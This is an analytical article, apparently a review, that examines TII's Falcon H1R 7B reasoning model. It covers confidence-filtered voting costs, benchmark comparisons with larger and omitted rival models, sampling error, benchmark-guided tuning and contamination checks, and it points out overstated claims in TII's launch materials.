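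For the final vote, TII tried a simple count of the surviving traces and four versions that weight each vote by a measure of confidence. All five gave nearly the same accuracy, which Chaabane and colleagues take as a sign that the filter leaves a high-quality set of traces. This is weak evidence, because Fu and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted votes both averaged 83.0 percent across 23 combinations of model and benchmark with no filtering. Confidence scores differ too little between traces (17 against 15, for example) for the weights to matter much.

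### The results and what they cost

TII ran the method on six models and four benchmarks. The fourth, AMO-Bench, consists of olympiad-level mathematics, and TII used the 39 problems whose answers a program can check. The voted answers had these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | GPQA-Diamond | AMO-Bench (39 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon H1R 7B | 96.7 | 96.7 | 70.2 | 35.9 |
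| Qwen3-8B | 80.0 | 80.0 | 60.9 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 90.0 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 25.6 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 53.3 | 43.3 | 61.1 | 7.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 86.7 | 83.3 | 73.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.7 | 86.7 | 70.1 | 28.2 |

To get them, the models generated this many tokens per benchmark, in millions:

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | GPQA-Diamond | AMO-Bench (39 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
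| Falcon H1R 7B | 89.8 | 95.1 | 452.3 | 216.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 138.3 | 177.2 | 451.3 | 320.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 145.5 | 174.5 | 454.9 | 487.9 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 156.0 | 166.8 | 355.0 | 279.4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 123.9 | 145.9 | 613.0 | 276.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 134.4 | 174.8 | 460.0 | 364.8 |

Falcon has the highest accuracy on all three mathematics benchmarks and comes second to Phi-4 on GPQA-Diamond. It leads the next model by only two problems on AIME24, three on AIME25 and three on AMO-Bench (14 solved against 11). On GPQA-Diamond, its 0.1-point lead over Qwen3-32B is less than one question.

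The DeepSeek model's 82.8 percent accuracy on AIME25 doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 30, but it does match 24 out of 29, so that run may be missing a problem.

Dividing Falcon's totals by the number of problems, and then by 512, gives the cost of a question and of an average trace:

| Benchmark | Problems | Tokens per problem | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 3.0 million | 5,800 |
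| AIME25 | 30 | 3.2 million | 6,200 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 2.3 million | 4,500 |
| AMO-Bench | 39 | 5.6 million | 10,900 |

At the 1,500 tokens per second per GPU that TII measured in its speed tests, one AIME25 problem would take one GPU about 35 minutes.

The average of 6,200 tokens includes both complete traces and ones that the software stopped, and their lengths differ widely. If complete traces average 20,000 tokens, as they did in reinforcement learning, the 16 warm-up traces and the 50 or so later survivors would take about 1.3 million of the 3.2 million tokens used per problem. The stopped traces would then average only about 4,000 tokens each. On the same assumption, a single attempt at all 30 problems takes 0.6 million tokens. The vote uses about 160 times as many, and it raised Falcon's AIME25 score from 83.1 to 96.7 percent, or about four more problems.

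Falcon needs much less computation than Qwen3-32B, a larger model, when voting is used with both. On AIME25 it solved three more problems with roughly an eighth of the computation, because it used 46 percent fewer tokens and each token takes about a quarter of the arithmetic. On GPQA-Diamond it matched Qwen3-32B with about a quarter of the computation, because the token counts were almost equal.

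### The claims about token savings

In their introduction, Chaabane and colleagues report that Falcon reached 96.7 percent on AIME25 with 38 percent fewer tokens than DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained on solutions from its much larger R1. Their table shows a saving of 46 percent on AIME25 (95.1 million tokens against 174.5 million) and 38 percent on AIME24, so they probably copied the figure from the wrong column. The mistake slightly understates Falcon's performance. TII's launch post also understates it by describing Falcon's AIME scores as "matching the best 14/32B systems", when they are 10 points higher than those of the two larger models TII tested.

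Falcon generated the fewest tokens over the four benchmarks together, 21 percent fewer than Qwen3-8B, but not on every benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, which accounts for more than half of all the tokens Falcon generated in the experiment, it used 452.3 million, slightly more than Qwen3-8B and 27 percent more than NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B. This contradicts Chaabane and colleagues' claim that Falcon "consistently generates substantially fewer tokens while maintaining high accuracy across all benchmarks".

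The mathematics results don't show that Falcon reasons more briefly. A low token total can come from short traces or from early stopping, and TII hasn't published the length of Falcon's complete traces on these benchmarks. Falcon averaged 20,000 tokens in reinforcement learning, while complete traces on AIME25 run to roughly 18,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 16,000 for Qwen3-32B, although the problems were different. If Falcon's AIME25 traces are similarly long, most of the reduction comes from stopping them early, and someone who asks a question once and reads one answer saves no tokens. TII acknowledges in the launch post that outside testers measured relatively high token use.

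Chaabane and colleagues attribute the savings partly to "well-calibrated confidence estimates". But the software sets the threshold relative to each model's own warm-up traces, so the strict setting stops around 90 percent of any model's traces, whether or not the model is well calibrated. If the estimates were well calibrated, the surviving traces would be right more often than the stopped ones, but TII doesn't report accuracy for either group.

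### Gains over single attempts

Voting improved Falcon's score by 8.6 points on AIME24, 13.6 on AIME25 and 8.9 on GPQA-Diamond. The AIME25 gain is typical of the models TII tested. The four others with published single-attempt scores gained 7 to 16 points on that test, so most of Falcon's lead existed before the vote.

Falcon did not visibly gain from voting on AMO-Bench, scoring 36.3 percent in single attempts and 35.9 percent with the vote, while the same four models gained between 1 and 7 points. The single-attempt test apparently covered the full benchmark and the vote only the 39 checkable problems, so if those are harder for Falcon, the comparison could hide a real gain. Falcon may also either solve each problem fairly reliably or keep arriving at the same wrong answer, in which case more votes can't help.

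The GPQA-Diamond results for two of the rivals look too low, which makes Falcon's 10-point lead over one of them, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, doubtful. The DeepSeek model got 59.9 percent in TII's vote, below the 61.4 percent it scored with a single attempt in TII's own tests. Fu and colleagues measured 71.7 percent with the same number of traces and the same threshold. Qwen3-8B also did not gain from voting in TII's run, and its 60.9 percent is four points below Fu and colleagues' result. The cause may be that TII extracted answers with a parser built for mathematics, whereas GPQA answers are multiple-choice letters, but TII used the same parser for Falcon.

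### Missing comparisons

TII left out two of the strongest models from its single-attempt tests, GPT-OSS-20B and Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker. GPT-OSS-20B matters most, because it was the only model to beat Falcon on AIME25 in single attempts. Fu and colleagues ran it with the strict threshold and the 95 percent agreement rule:

| | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 tokens | AIME25 accuracy | AIME25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
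| Falcon H1R 7B (TII) | 96.7 | 89.8 million | 96.7 | 95.1 million |
| GPT-OSS-20B (Fu and colleagues) | 95.7 | 111 million | 96.1 | 121 million |

The accuracies are practically equal, since one problem is worth 3.3 points. Falcon used about a fifth fewer tokens even without the agreement rule, and the rule would probably have widened that gap. But the test conditions differed. Fu and colleagues set GPT-OSS-20B to its highest reasoning effort and allowed 130K tokens per trace, twice TII's limit. This rough comparison therefore supports the claim that Falcon uses fewer tokens better than the claim that it is more accurate. With plain voting and no filter, GPT-OSS-20B also scored 96.7 percent on AIME24 and 95.3 on AIME25, but used more than 550 million tokens on each.

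There is no score for Falcon with plain majority voting, so nobody can tell how much of its 96.7 percent comes from DeepConf and how much from having 512 attempts.

TII also published no results for smaller numbers of traces, which most users would prefer. In Fu and colleagues' tests with the strict filter, Qwen3-32B scored 87.9 percent on AIME24 with 32 traces and 89.5 percent with 512. That 1.6-point gain took 13 times as many tokens. If Falcon behaves similarly, a few dozen traces would give most of the benefit.

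### When confidence filtering works

Strict filtering raised accuracy on average, but its effect varied widely. Across the 23 combinations of model and benchmark that Fu and colleagues tested on complete traces, keeping the most confident 10 percent raised the average from 83.0 to 84.4 percent. The filter raised the DeepSeek model from 69.6 to 79.0 percent on HMMT25, a set of problems from a Harvard-MIT student tournament, but lowered Qwen3-8B from 82.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME25. The lenient filter changed little, with an average of 83.1 percent.

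The losses come from problems where the model is confidently wrong. If 300 of 512 traces reach the right answer and 212 share a wrong one, a plain vote picks the right answer. But if the wrong traces are the more confident ones, they may make up 30 of the 51 that survive the filter, and the vote then picks the wrong answer.

How often this happens depends on the model's training as well as its design. The DeepSeek model has the same architecture as Qwen3-8B and differs only in its further training. Yet on AIME25, the strict filter lowered Qwen3-8B's score by almost five points and raised the DeepSeek model's by five. Results for other models are therefore a poor guide to the filter's effect on Falcon.

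A more basic objection is that the confidence score may be mostly a roundabout measure of length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 8,000 traces from a 1.5B reasoning model on two mathematics benchmarks, the competition problems of MATH500 and the school word problems of GSM8K. The test was how often a correct trace gets a better score than a wrong trace for the same problem, where 50 percent is chance:

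| Ranking method | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest group confidence | 58.5 | 62.5 |
| Shortest trace first | 71.5 | 63.6 |
| Lowest group confidence, effect of length removed | 48.6 | 52.0 |

Ranking traces by length alone worked as well as the confidence score or better, and with the effect of length removed, the score did no better than chance. This is partly because confidence drifts slowly up and down over thousands of tokens, so a longer trace has more chances to hit a low point, whether or not its reasoning is sound. Within individual MATH500 traces, the lowest group confidence fell by 0.74 as the text grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the same values into random order, which removes the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15.

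Stopping traces early was no better than sampling fewer of them. With half the compute of a full run, sampling fewer traces scored 90.0 percent on MATH500, while the best confidence-based stopping rule scored 88.4 percent. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

These conditions were unfavourable to DeepConf. The plain vote on MATH500 already reached 92.0 percent, and only 92.5 percent of the problems had a correct answer among their 16 traces, so no filter could have gained more than half a point. Many traces were also shorter than the 2,048-token window, so their lowest group confidence was just the average over the trace. Mallappa accepts that filtering may still work for larger models on harder problems, where Fu and colleagues found their gains. But Fu and colleagues did not compare their confidence scores with ranking by length, so length could explain part of those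 gains too.

Where the uncertain stretch falls in a trace also matters. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) sampled 128 traces for each question from the same 1.5B model and trained a small network to predict from confidence values alone whether a trace would end correctly. Windows near the end of a trace were generally the most informative. Fu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in larger models. Keeping the top 10 percent of traces by confidence in their last tenth gave an average accuracy of 84.6 percent, while using the first tenth gave 81.9 percent, worse than no filter. Liu, Liu and Ran also found that weighting votes by their network's predictions worked better than plain voting or fixed formulas such as average confidence over the last tokens, but unlike DeepConf, the network must be trained on questions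 with known answers.

This is awkward for early stopping, which saves the most tokens when it acts before the informative part of the trace. By the estimate above, the software stopped most of Falcon's AIME25 traces after about 4,000 tokens, a fifth of the way through a typical one. Falcon's high scores show that enough good traces survived on those problems, but not that the filter picked them out. With the same 3.2 million tokens per problem, TII could have generated about 160 complete traces and counted every vote. It has not published that comparison, which would directly test how much DeepConf helps this model.

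## TII's benchmark results against larger models

TII tested Falcon H1R against five larger models on 13 benchmarks. Falcon H1R wins 43 of the 65 comparisons when it answers each question once, without a vote among 512 traces. Most of that advantage comes from contest mathematics, where it wins 24 of 25 comparisons. On the other eight benchmarks, it wins 19 of 40, and Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker and GPT-OSS-20B each beat it more often than they lose to it.

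### The benchmarks and test settings

Chaabane and colleagues chose five mathematics benchmarks, four for code and tool use, and four they call general:

| Benchmark | Content | Attempts per question | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, AIME25 | 30 contest problems each | 16 | 65,536 |
| HMMT25 | Harvard-MIT tournament problems | 16 | 65,536 |
| AMO-Bench | 50 problems of olympiad level or harder | 16 | 65,536 |
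| MATH500 | 500 medium to hard contest problems | 1 | 32,768 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming puzzles from contest sites | 3 | 65,536 |
| SciCode | Code for scientific research problems | 3 | 65,536 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Telecom support for a simulated customer | 3 | 32,768 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 47 tasks on a computer's command line | 3 | 32,768 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 5 | 32,768 |
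| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions from 14 fields | 3 | 32,768 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 very hard questions, text only | 1 | 65,536 |
| IFBench | Exact instructions about the form of an answer | 1 | 32,768 |

The technical report is inconsistent about SciCode, with one attempt in the list of settings and three in the text.

TII used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether answers to Humanity's Last Exam matched the official ones, and a large Qwen3 model to simulate the customer in τ²-Bench. It ran most of the rival models itself, with the settings their developers recommend. For Apriel and GPT-OSS-20B on τ²-Bench and Terminal-Bench Hard, it took the scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models independently.

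### The scores

The table gives pass@1 in percent. For SciCode, which divides each problem into smaller steps, it gives the share of steps solved.

| Benchmark | Falcon H1R 7B | Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | Apriel-1.5-15b | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Nemotron-H-47B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 79.4 | 64.6 |
| AIME25 | 83.1 | 71.2 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 71.0 | 51.4 |
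| HMMT25 | 64.9 | 47.7 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 49.8 | 34.2 |
| AMO-Bench | 36.3 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 21.3 | 7.0 |
| MATH500 | 97.4 | 95.4 | 97.2 | 94.8 | 96.8 | 91.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6 | 53.1 | 53.0 | 72.0 | 61.0 | 47.4 |
| SciCode | 28.3 | 29.8 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 36.4 | 26.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 4.9 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 25.4 | 0.0 | 68.4 | 60.2 | 29.8 | 11.4 |
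| GPQA-Diamond | 61.3 | 67.9 | 68.2 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 56.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 72.1 | 79.2 | 76.5 | 75.6 | 73.9 | 78.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.1 | 5.9 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| IFBench | 53.4 | 51.7 | 55.8 | 69.4 | 35.4 | 34.3 |
| **Benchmarks on which Falcon leads** | | **10** | **6** | **6** | **9** | **12** |

TII also tested two models close to Falcon's size, and Falcon scores higher than both on most benchmarks. It beats Qwen3-8B on 10, ties on two and loses only on τ²-Bench. It beats DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B on 12 and loses on GPQA-Diamond by 0.1 points.

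### The claim tested rival by rival

Falcon beats Nemotron-H-47B, the largest of the five, on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro, often by a wide margin. But Nemotron-H-47B was easy to beat by January 2026, since Qwen3-8B also beats it on 11 of the 13 benchmarks in TII's own results. Falcon's SciCode win also depends on counting individual steps solved rather than complete problems. Falcon solved 3.9 percent of the complete problems and Nemotron-H-47B solved 4.6 percent.

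Falcon scores 11 to 21 points higher than Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B on the four hardest mathematics benchmarks, but 7 points lower on both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. One of Falcon's ten wins, on τ²-Bench, is weak evidence of ability because Phi-4 and the DeepSeek model both scored zero. These scores suggest that the two models could not write tool calls in the form the test requires.

The comparison with Qwen3-32B best supports TII's claim. Qwen3-32B has about four times as many parameters as Falcon and uses all of them on every token, yet Falcon leads it by 9 to 15 points on the four hardest mathematics benchmarks, by 8 on LiveCodeBench and by 18 on IFBench. The four benchmarks where Falcon trails are SciCode (by 8 points), GPQA-Diamond (6), τ²-Bench (4) and MMLU-Pro (2).

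Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker, from the software company ServiceNow, does much better against Falcon. Falcon scores higher on all five mathematics benchmarks, but by less than 4 points on each except AMO-Bench. Its only other lead is on LiveCodeBench, where TII's score for Apriel is doubtful. Apriel leads by 43 points on τ²-Bench, the largest gap between Falcon and any of the five models.

GPT-OSS-20B also beats Falcon on seven of the 13 benchmarks. Falcon leads on the other six, but by only 0.1 points each on HMMT25 and GPQA-Diamond. Its clearest lead is on AMO-Bench, where it scores ten points higher. GPT-OSS-20B leads by 16 points on instruction following and by 35 on τ²-Bench.

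TII claimed that Falcon was "consistently matching or outperforming" these models. If a deficit of less than 3 points counts as a match, Falcon matches or beats its rivals in 48 of the 65 comparisons. Of the 17 it loses, 11 are against Apriel and GPT-OSS-20B. Plain averages over all 13 benchmarks show the same split: GPT-OSS-20B has 57.4, Apriel 55.6, Falcon 53.5, Qwen3-32B 48.7, Phi-4 45.9 and Nemotron-H-47B 39.2. The claim is therefore reasonable for Qwen3-32B, Phi-4 and Nemotron-H-47B, but "consistently" is wrong for Apriel and GPT-OSS-20B unless TII means mathematics alone.

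### Strengths and weaknesses by subject

Falcon's results closely reflect what it was trained on. According to VentureBeat, mathematics made up 56.8 percent of the tokens in supervised fine-tuning and code 29.8 percent, which leaves about 13 percent for science, conversation, instructions, safety and tool use. The reinforcement learning that followed used only mathematics.

Falcon's clearest weakness is knowledge. All five larger models beat it on MMLU-Pro, and three beat it on GPQA-Diamond by at least 6 points. A smaller model has fewer parameters to store facts, and a long reasoning trace can't easily recover a fact the model never learned. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the same explanation for gpt-oss-20b's weaker results on GPQA. Chaabane and colleagues consider lower scores on knowledge-intensive tests a reasonable tradeoff for their emphasis on reasoning.

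Falcon comes second only to Apriel on Humanity's Last Exam, even though the test is full of specialist questions. This is probably because mathematics is the exam's largest subject.

Falcon does well on coding contest puzzles but poorly on scientific programming. Four of the five larger models beat it on SciCode, including two that it beats by more than 15 points on LiveCodeBench. Like mathematics problems, contest puzzles are short and self-contained, with definite answers. SciCode requires a model to know scientific methods and build a program over several steps.

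Falcon is also weak as an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. It scored 25.4 on τ²-Bench, lower than Qwen3-8B. On Terminal-Bench Hard, it scored 4.9 percent, which corresponds to seven successes in 141 runs (three attempts at each of 47 tasks). Qwen3-32B had four successes.

### The launch post and the press

TII's launch post presents the results more favourably than the technical report, mainly because it leaves out GPT-OSS-20B. The post calls Falcon's 68.6 on LiveCodeBench the "highest of all models", but GPT-OSS-20B scored 72.0 in the report. It also lists Apriel as the next best model after Falcon on AIME25, although GPT-OSS-20B beat both. The report makes a similar omission in its text, which ranks Falcon second on IFBench even though the report's results put it third, behind GPT-OSS-20B and Apriel.

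TII also averages the scores by subject in the post. The table adds GPT-OSS-20B, calculated from the scores in the report, and a second version of the code average:

| Group | Falcon H1R 7B | GPT-OSS-20B | Apriel-1.5-15b | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 74.0 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 63.7 |
| Code and agentic, as in the post | 34.0 | 38.9 | 31.6 | 33.4 |
| Code and agentic, with τ²-Bench | 31.8 | 44.3 | 40.8 | 32.5 |
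| General | 49.5 | 54.0 | 53.1 | 46.2 |

TII reports a "code and agentic" average of 33.95 for Falcon and calls it the highest in the group. This average covers LiveCodeBench, SciCode and Terminal-Bench Hard but omits τ²-Bench Telecom, one of the report's two agent tests. With τ²-Bench included, Falcon falls behind Qwen3-32B and far behind Apriel. GPT-OSS-20B scores higher than Falcon with or without it. When all the models and tests are included, Falcon keeps first place only in mathematics.

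TII's press release and the coverage of it confused the code figures further. In the release, which the London newspaper City AM carried, TII gives 68.6 percent as the accuracy on "Code and Agentic Tasks", although that is the LiveCodeBench score alone. The release then lists three benchmarks and 34 percent without making clear that this is their average. Mitchell (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's Falcon H1R 7B raises bar for compact AI*, kept the release's labels. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R* reversed the two figures, giving 34 percent for LiveCodeBench and 68.6 percent for coding and agentic tasks as a whole. VentureBeat assigned 68.6 percent to the right benchmark but repeated TII's statement that no tested model scored higher.

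### How much could be chance

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and a small change in luck can reorder the models. If TII repeated the test with 16 new attempts at the same 30 problems, Falcon's score would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of at most

√(0.831 × 0.169 / 480) = 0.017, or 1.7 points,

where 480 is the total number of attempts. But the 30 problems are themselves a small sample of the problems such a contest could contain, and extra attempts don't make that sample any larger.

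*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports averages and error bars for eight runs on AIME25. Qwen3-8B averaged 61.2 percent with an error of 7.7 points, and Qwen3-4B averaged 58.3 percent with an error of 8.3 points. Falcon's higher score leaves less room for variation, so a comparable error would be about 6 points. The 95 percent range for its true ability on such problems would then be roughly 71 to 95 percent.

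Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than individual scores, because all the models are tested on the same problems and an unusually hard set lowers every score. Falcon's 12-point lead over Qwen3-32B on AIME25 amounts to nearly four problems, and its leads on AIME24, HMMT25 and AMO-Bench are similar. Such consistent leads across four benchmarks are very unlikely to be luck. The differences of 2 to 4 points between Falcon and Apriel on AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25 are much less certain, and Falcon and GPT-OSS-20B are effectively tied on AIME25.

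Sampling error is smaller on the larger benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has roughly 12,000 questions, which gives a standard error of less than half a point, so Falcon's losses there are real. On the 2,158 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the standard error is about 0.7 points. Falcon's 2.8-point lead over Qwen3-32B is probably real, but the gaps of about one point to Apriel and GPT-OSS-20B could be due to chance. MATH500 is large enough but too easy to separate the models, since seven of the eight that TII tested score between 94.8 and 97.4 percent.

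### Benchmarks that guided the training

TII used several of these benchmarks to guide development, which tends to inflate the final scores on them. For reinforcement learning, TII used AIME24 to choose the temperature and AIME25, LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond to choose the subject. It also considered the average over the wider set, so every benchmark in the report had at least a small influence on which model TII released.

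The inflation from any one decision is probably modest. When TII chose the subject for reinforcement learning, it compared six versions of the model on AIME25, including the one from before that stage. If all six had been equally good, chance would have raised the best one's score by at most about 2 points. That is more than half of the 3.5-point gain on AIME25 that TII reports for this stage, but small compared with Falcon's 12-point lead over Qwen3-32B. Earlier choices, such as the learning rate and the mixture of subjects, add an unknown amount, because TII does not name the benchmarks it used or say how many trials it ran.

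HMMT25 and AMO-Bench are better evidence than the two AIME sets because TII does not report tuning individual settings on them. Falcon also does well on these two benchmarks, leading Qwen3-32B by 15 points on each. On AMO-Bench, it leads GPT-OSS-20B by ten points, or five of the 50 problems.

### Benchmark questions in the training data

A model can also score too high because its training data included the test questions, a problem called contamination. Chaabane and colleagues searched their data for exact copies of the benchmark text and found none for 12 of the benchmarks. For MMLU-Pro, the contamination rate was 0.0005 percent in the fine-tuning data and 0.035 percent in the reinforcement learning data.

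An exact search is a weak test because it misses problems that have been reworded, translated or typeset differently, and contest problems circulate online in many such forms. A model that trained on a reworded AIME problem with a full solution would have much the same advantage as one that trained on the original. Some developers search more thoroughly. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that NVIDIA checked its 133-billion-token collection of mathematical web pages with LLM Decontaminator, a program that uses a language model to find rephrased test questions. TII gives figures only for its two stages of reasoning training, not for the much larger collection used to train the base model.

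The scores show no obvious sign of memorised problems. If Falcon had been trained on many of the older AIME24 problems, its score would probably drop unusually steeply on AIME25. It drops 5 points, while six of the seven other models drop between 6 and 13 and GPT-OSS-20B gains one. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because both exams had been public for months before the release and the training data could contain problems from both. AMO-Bench provides stronger evidence because it uses problems written specially for the benchmark, which had less time and opportunity to spread. Falcon has its largest lead over the next best model on AMO-Bench, which counts against memorisation as the main reason for its results.

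### How TII's runs of its rivals compare with other results

Developers usually know how to get the best results from their own models, and Falcon is the only model in TII's table with that advantage. It therefore helps to compare TII's results for the rival models with those their developers published. OpenAI's figures come from its model card. Radhakrishna, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) report ServiceNow's figures in *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker*, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists Alibaba's figures for Qwen3-32B.

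| Model | Benchmark | TII's result | Developer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME24 | 83.3 | 92.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME25 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPQA-Diamond | 61.2 | 71.5 |
| Apriel-1.5-15b | AIME25 | 80.0 | 83.7 |
| Apriel-1.5-15b | LiveCodeBench | 53.0 | 71.6 |
| Apriel-1.5-15b | IFBench | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 67.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT25 | 49.8 | 51.8 |

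TII's results for Qwen3-32B look fair. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) lists the same model at 81.4 on AIME24 and 72.9 on AIME25, both within 2 points of TII's figures.

TII's scores for GPT-OSS-20B are 7 to 10 points lower than OpenAI's. The model has three levels of reasoning effort, and OpenAI published scores for each. Chaabane and colleagues do not say which level they used, but their AIME scores for the model fall between OpenAI's for medium and high effort. If OpenAI's high-effort scores were used instead, Falcon would lead GPT-OSS-20B on four benchmarks rather than six, losing its leads on AIME24 and GPQA-Diamond.

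Apriel's LiveCodeBench score is the strangest. Radhakrishna and colleagues measured 71.6 and quote 72.8 from Artificial Analysis, both far above TII's 53.0. They do not state the benchmark version, so the problems may differ from TII's, but that would hardly explain why Artificial Analysis had Apriel 16 points ahead of GPT-OSS-20B while TII has it 19 points behind. If ServiceNow's own results are right, Falcon trails Apriel on LiveCodeBench and AIME25 but matches it on Humanity's Last Exam.

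There is no sign that TII set out to make its rivals look bad. Its LiveCodeBench score for GPT-OSS-20B, 72.0, is 11 points higher than the one NVIDIA lists in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The larger problem is that results depend heavily on who runs the test. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME25, OpenAI reports 91.7 and TII reports 84.4, while Radhakrishna and colleagues quote a score of 61.7 from Artificial Analysis. VentureBeat compared TII's 83.1 for Falcon with Artificial Analysis's 82.7 for a newer Apriel and concluded that Falcon outperforms it, but a 0.4-point difference between scores from two testers can't support that conclusion.

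### What "larger" means for GPT-OSS-20B

GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The feed-forward part of each layer consists of 32 separate networks, called experts, and a small router picks four of them for each token. The model therefore uses only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters per token. Falcon uses all of its 7.59 billion, so it does about twice as much arithmetic per token as GPT-OSS-20B, despite having fewer parameters in total.

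Total parameters still matter for memory, because a computer has to hold all the experts. But OpenAI stores most of them in a format of 4.25 bits per parameter, so the complete file takes up 12.8 GiB, slightly less than Falcon's original 16-bit version. (Falcon's later FP8 version is smaller than both.) GPT-OSS-20B also has the smaller cache for long traces. Half of its 24 layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens, and the other 12 each have eight key-value heads of size 64. At 16-bit precision they need

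2 × 8 heads × 64 numbers × 12 layers × 2 bytes = 24,576 bytes, or 24 KiB per token,

compared with 44 KiB for Falcon.

OpenAI reports that GPT-OSS-20B uses more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem on average at high effort, about as many as Falcon averaged during reinforcement learning. At similar lengths, one attempt by GPT-OSS-20B would take roughly half as much computation as one by Falcon, although TII's claim puts it at 2.9 times Falcon's size. This is because GPT-OSS-20B uses only some of its parameters on each token. The other four models in TII's claim use all of theirs, so the size ratio is a fair guide to their computation per token.

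### Strong models of 2025 that TII did not compare

TII's selection also leaves out several small models from the second half of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen team had released updated versions of its Qwen3 models that summer, but TII compared Falcon with the original Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The table sets Falcon beside four omitted models, using scores from their developers:

| Model | AIME25 | HMMT25 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench v6 |
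|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon H1R 7B | 83.1 | 64.9 | 61.3 | 72.1 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 81.3 | 55.5 | 65.8 | 74.0 | 55.2 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 | 76.3 | n/a | 64.5 | n/a | n/a |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 85.0 | 71.4 | 73.4 | 80.9 | 66.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 89.1 | n/a | 73.0 | 78.3 | 68.3 |

The LiveCodeBench scores are the least comparable because Qwen tested the 4B model on problems from February to May 2025, while NVIDIA's figures for the last two models cover August 2024 to May 2025.

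Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 is the most awkward omission because it has about half as many parameters as Falcon. In Qwen's published results, it comes within 2 points of Falcon on AIME25 and beats it on both knowledge tests. Artificial Analysis measured the Qwen model at 82.7 on AIME25, so the near-tie does not depend on Qwen's own testing. Falcon has a clear lead on HMMT25 and probably on LiveCodeBench.

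The 4B model's results also show how quickly training methods were improving. When it was released in August 2025, Willison remarked in *Qwen3-4B Instruct and Thinking* that it somehow beat the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B on AIME25 and HMMT25. By then, a new model could outscore an older one with several times its parameters on contest mathematics. Falcon's wins over Qwen3-32B and Nemotron-H-47B fit this pattern and reflect the age of those models as much as their size.

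NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, also from August 2025, would have been the natural hybrid model to compare with Falcon. It also combines attention with Mamba-2, though in alternating layers. TII instead chose Nemotron-H-47B, which it called the current leading hybrid reasoning model. NVIDIA made the 9B model by shrinking a 12B one, and the scores in the table are for the 12B model. NVIDIA describes the two as comparable on most benchmarks. The 12B model scored 25 points higher on AIME25 than TII measured for Nemotron-H-47B, but 7 points lower than Falcon. Artificial Analysis gave the 9B model 69.7, so Falcon would have won this comparison on contest mathematics too. Comparing speeds would have been more interesting, since *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* reports three to six times the throughput of Qwen3-8B on long outputs, against at most twice for Falcon. However, NVIDIA used a much smaller GPU,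 on which Qwen3-8B's large cache is a greater handicap.

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 and Nemotron 3 Nano are mixture-of-experts models that each have about 30 billion parameters and use about 3 billion per token. Both beat Falcon on AIME25, and the Qwen model also beats it by 6.5 points on HMMT25, so Falcon's lead in mathematics over larger models depends partly on which ones TII tested. On the nine benchmarks that both NVIDIA and TII report, Falcon leads Nemotron 3 Nano only on LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam, by about half a point or less on each. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Nano on December 15, 2025, three weeks before Falcon, which was probably too late for TII to include it, but the Qwen model had been available for months.

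## Independent tests and comparison with later models

Artificial Analysis, a testing company whose scores TII had used for some rival models, evaluated Falcon H1R 7B soon after its release. On the nine benchmarks that both ran, the model scored about as well as TII had reported. But it did badly on a long-document test that TII had not run, and it used a lot of tokens.

### What a score of 16 means

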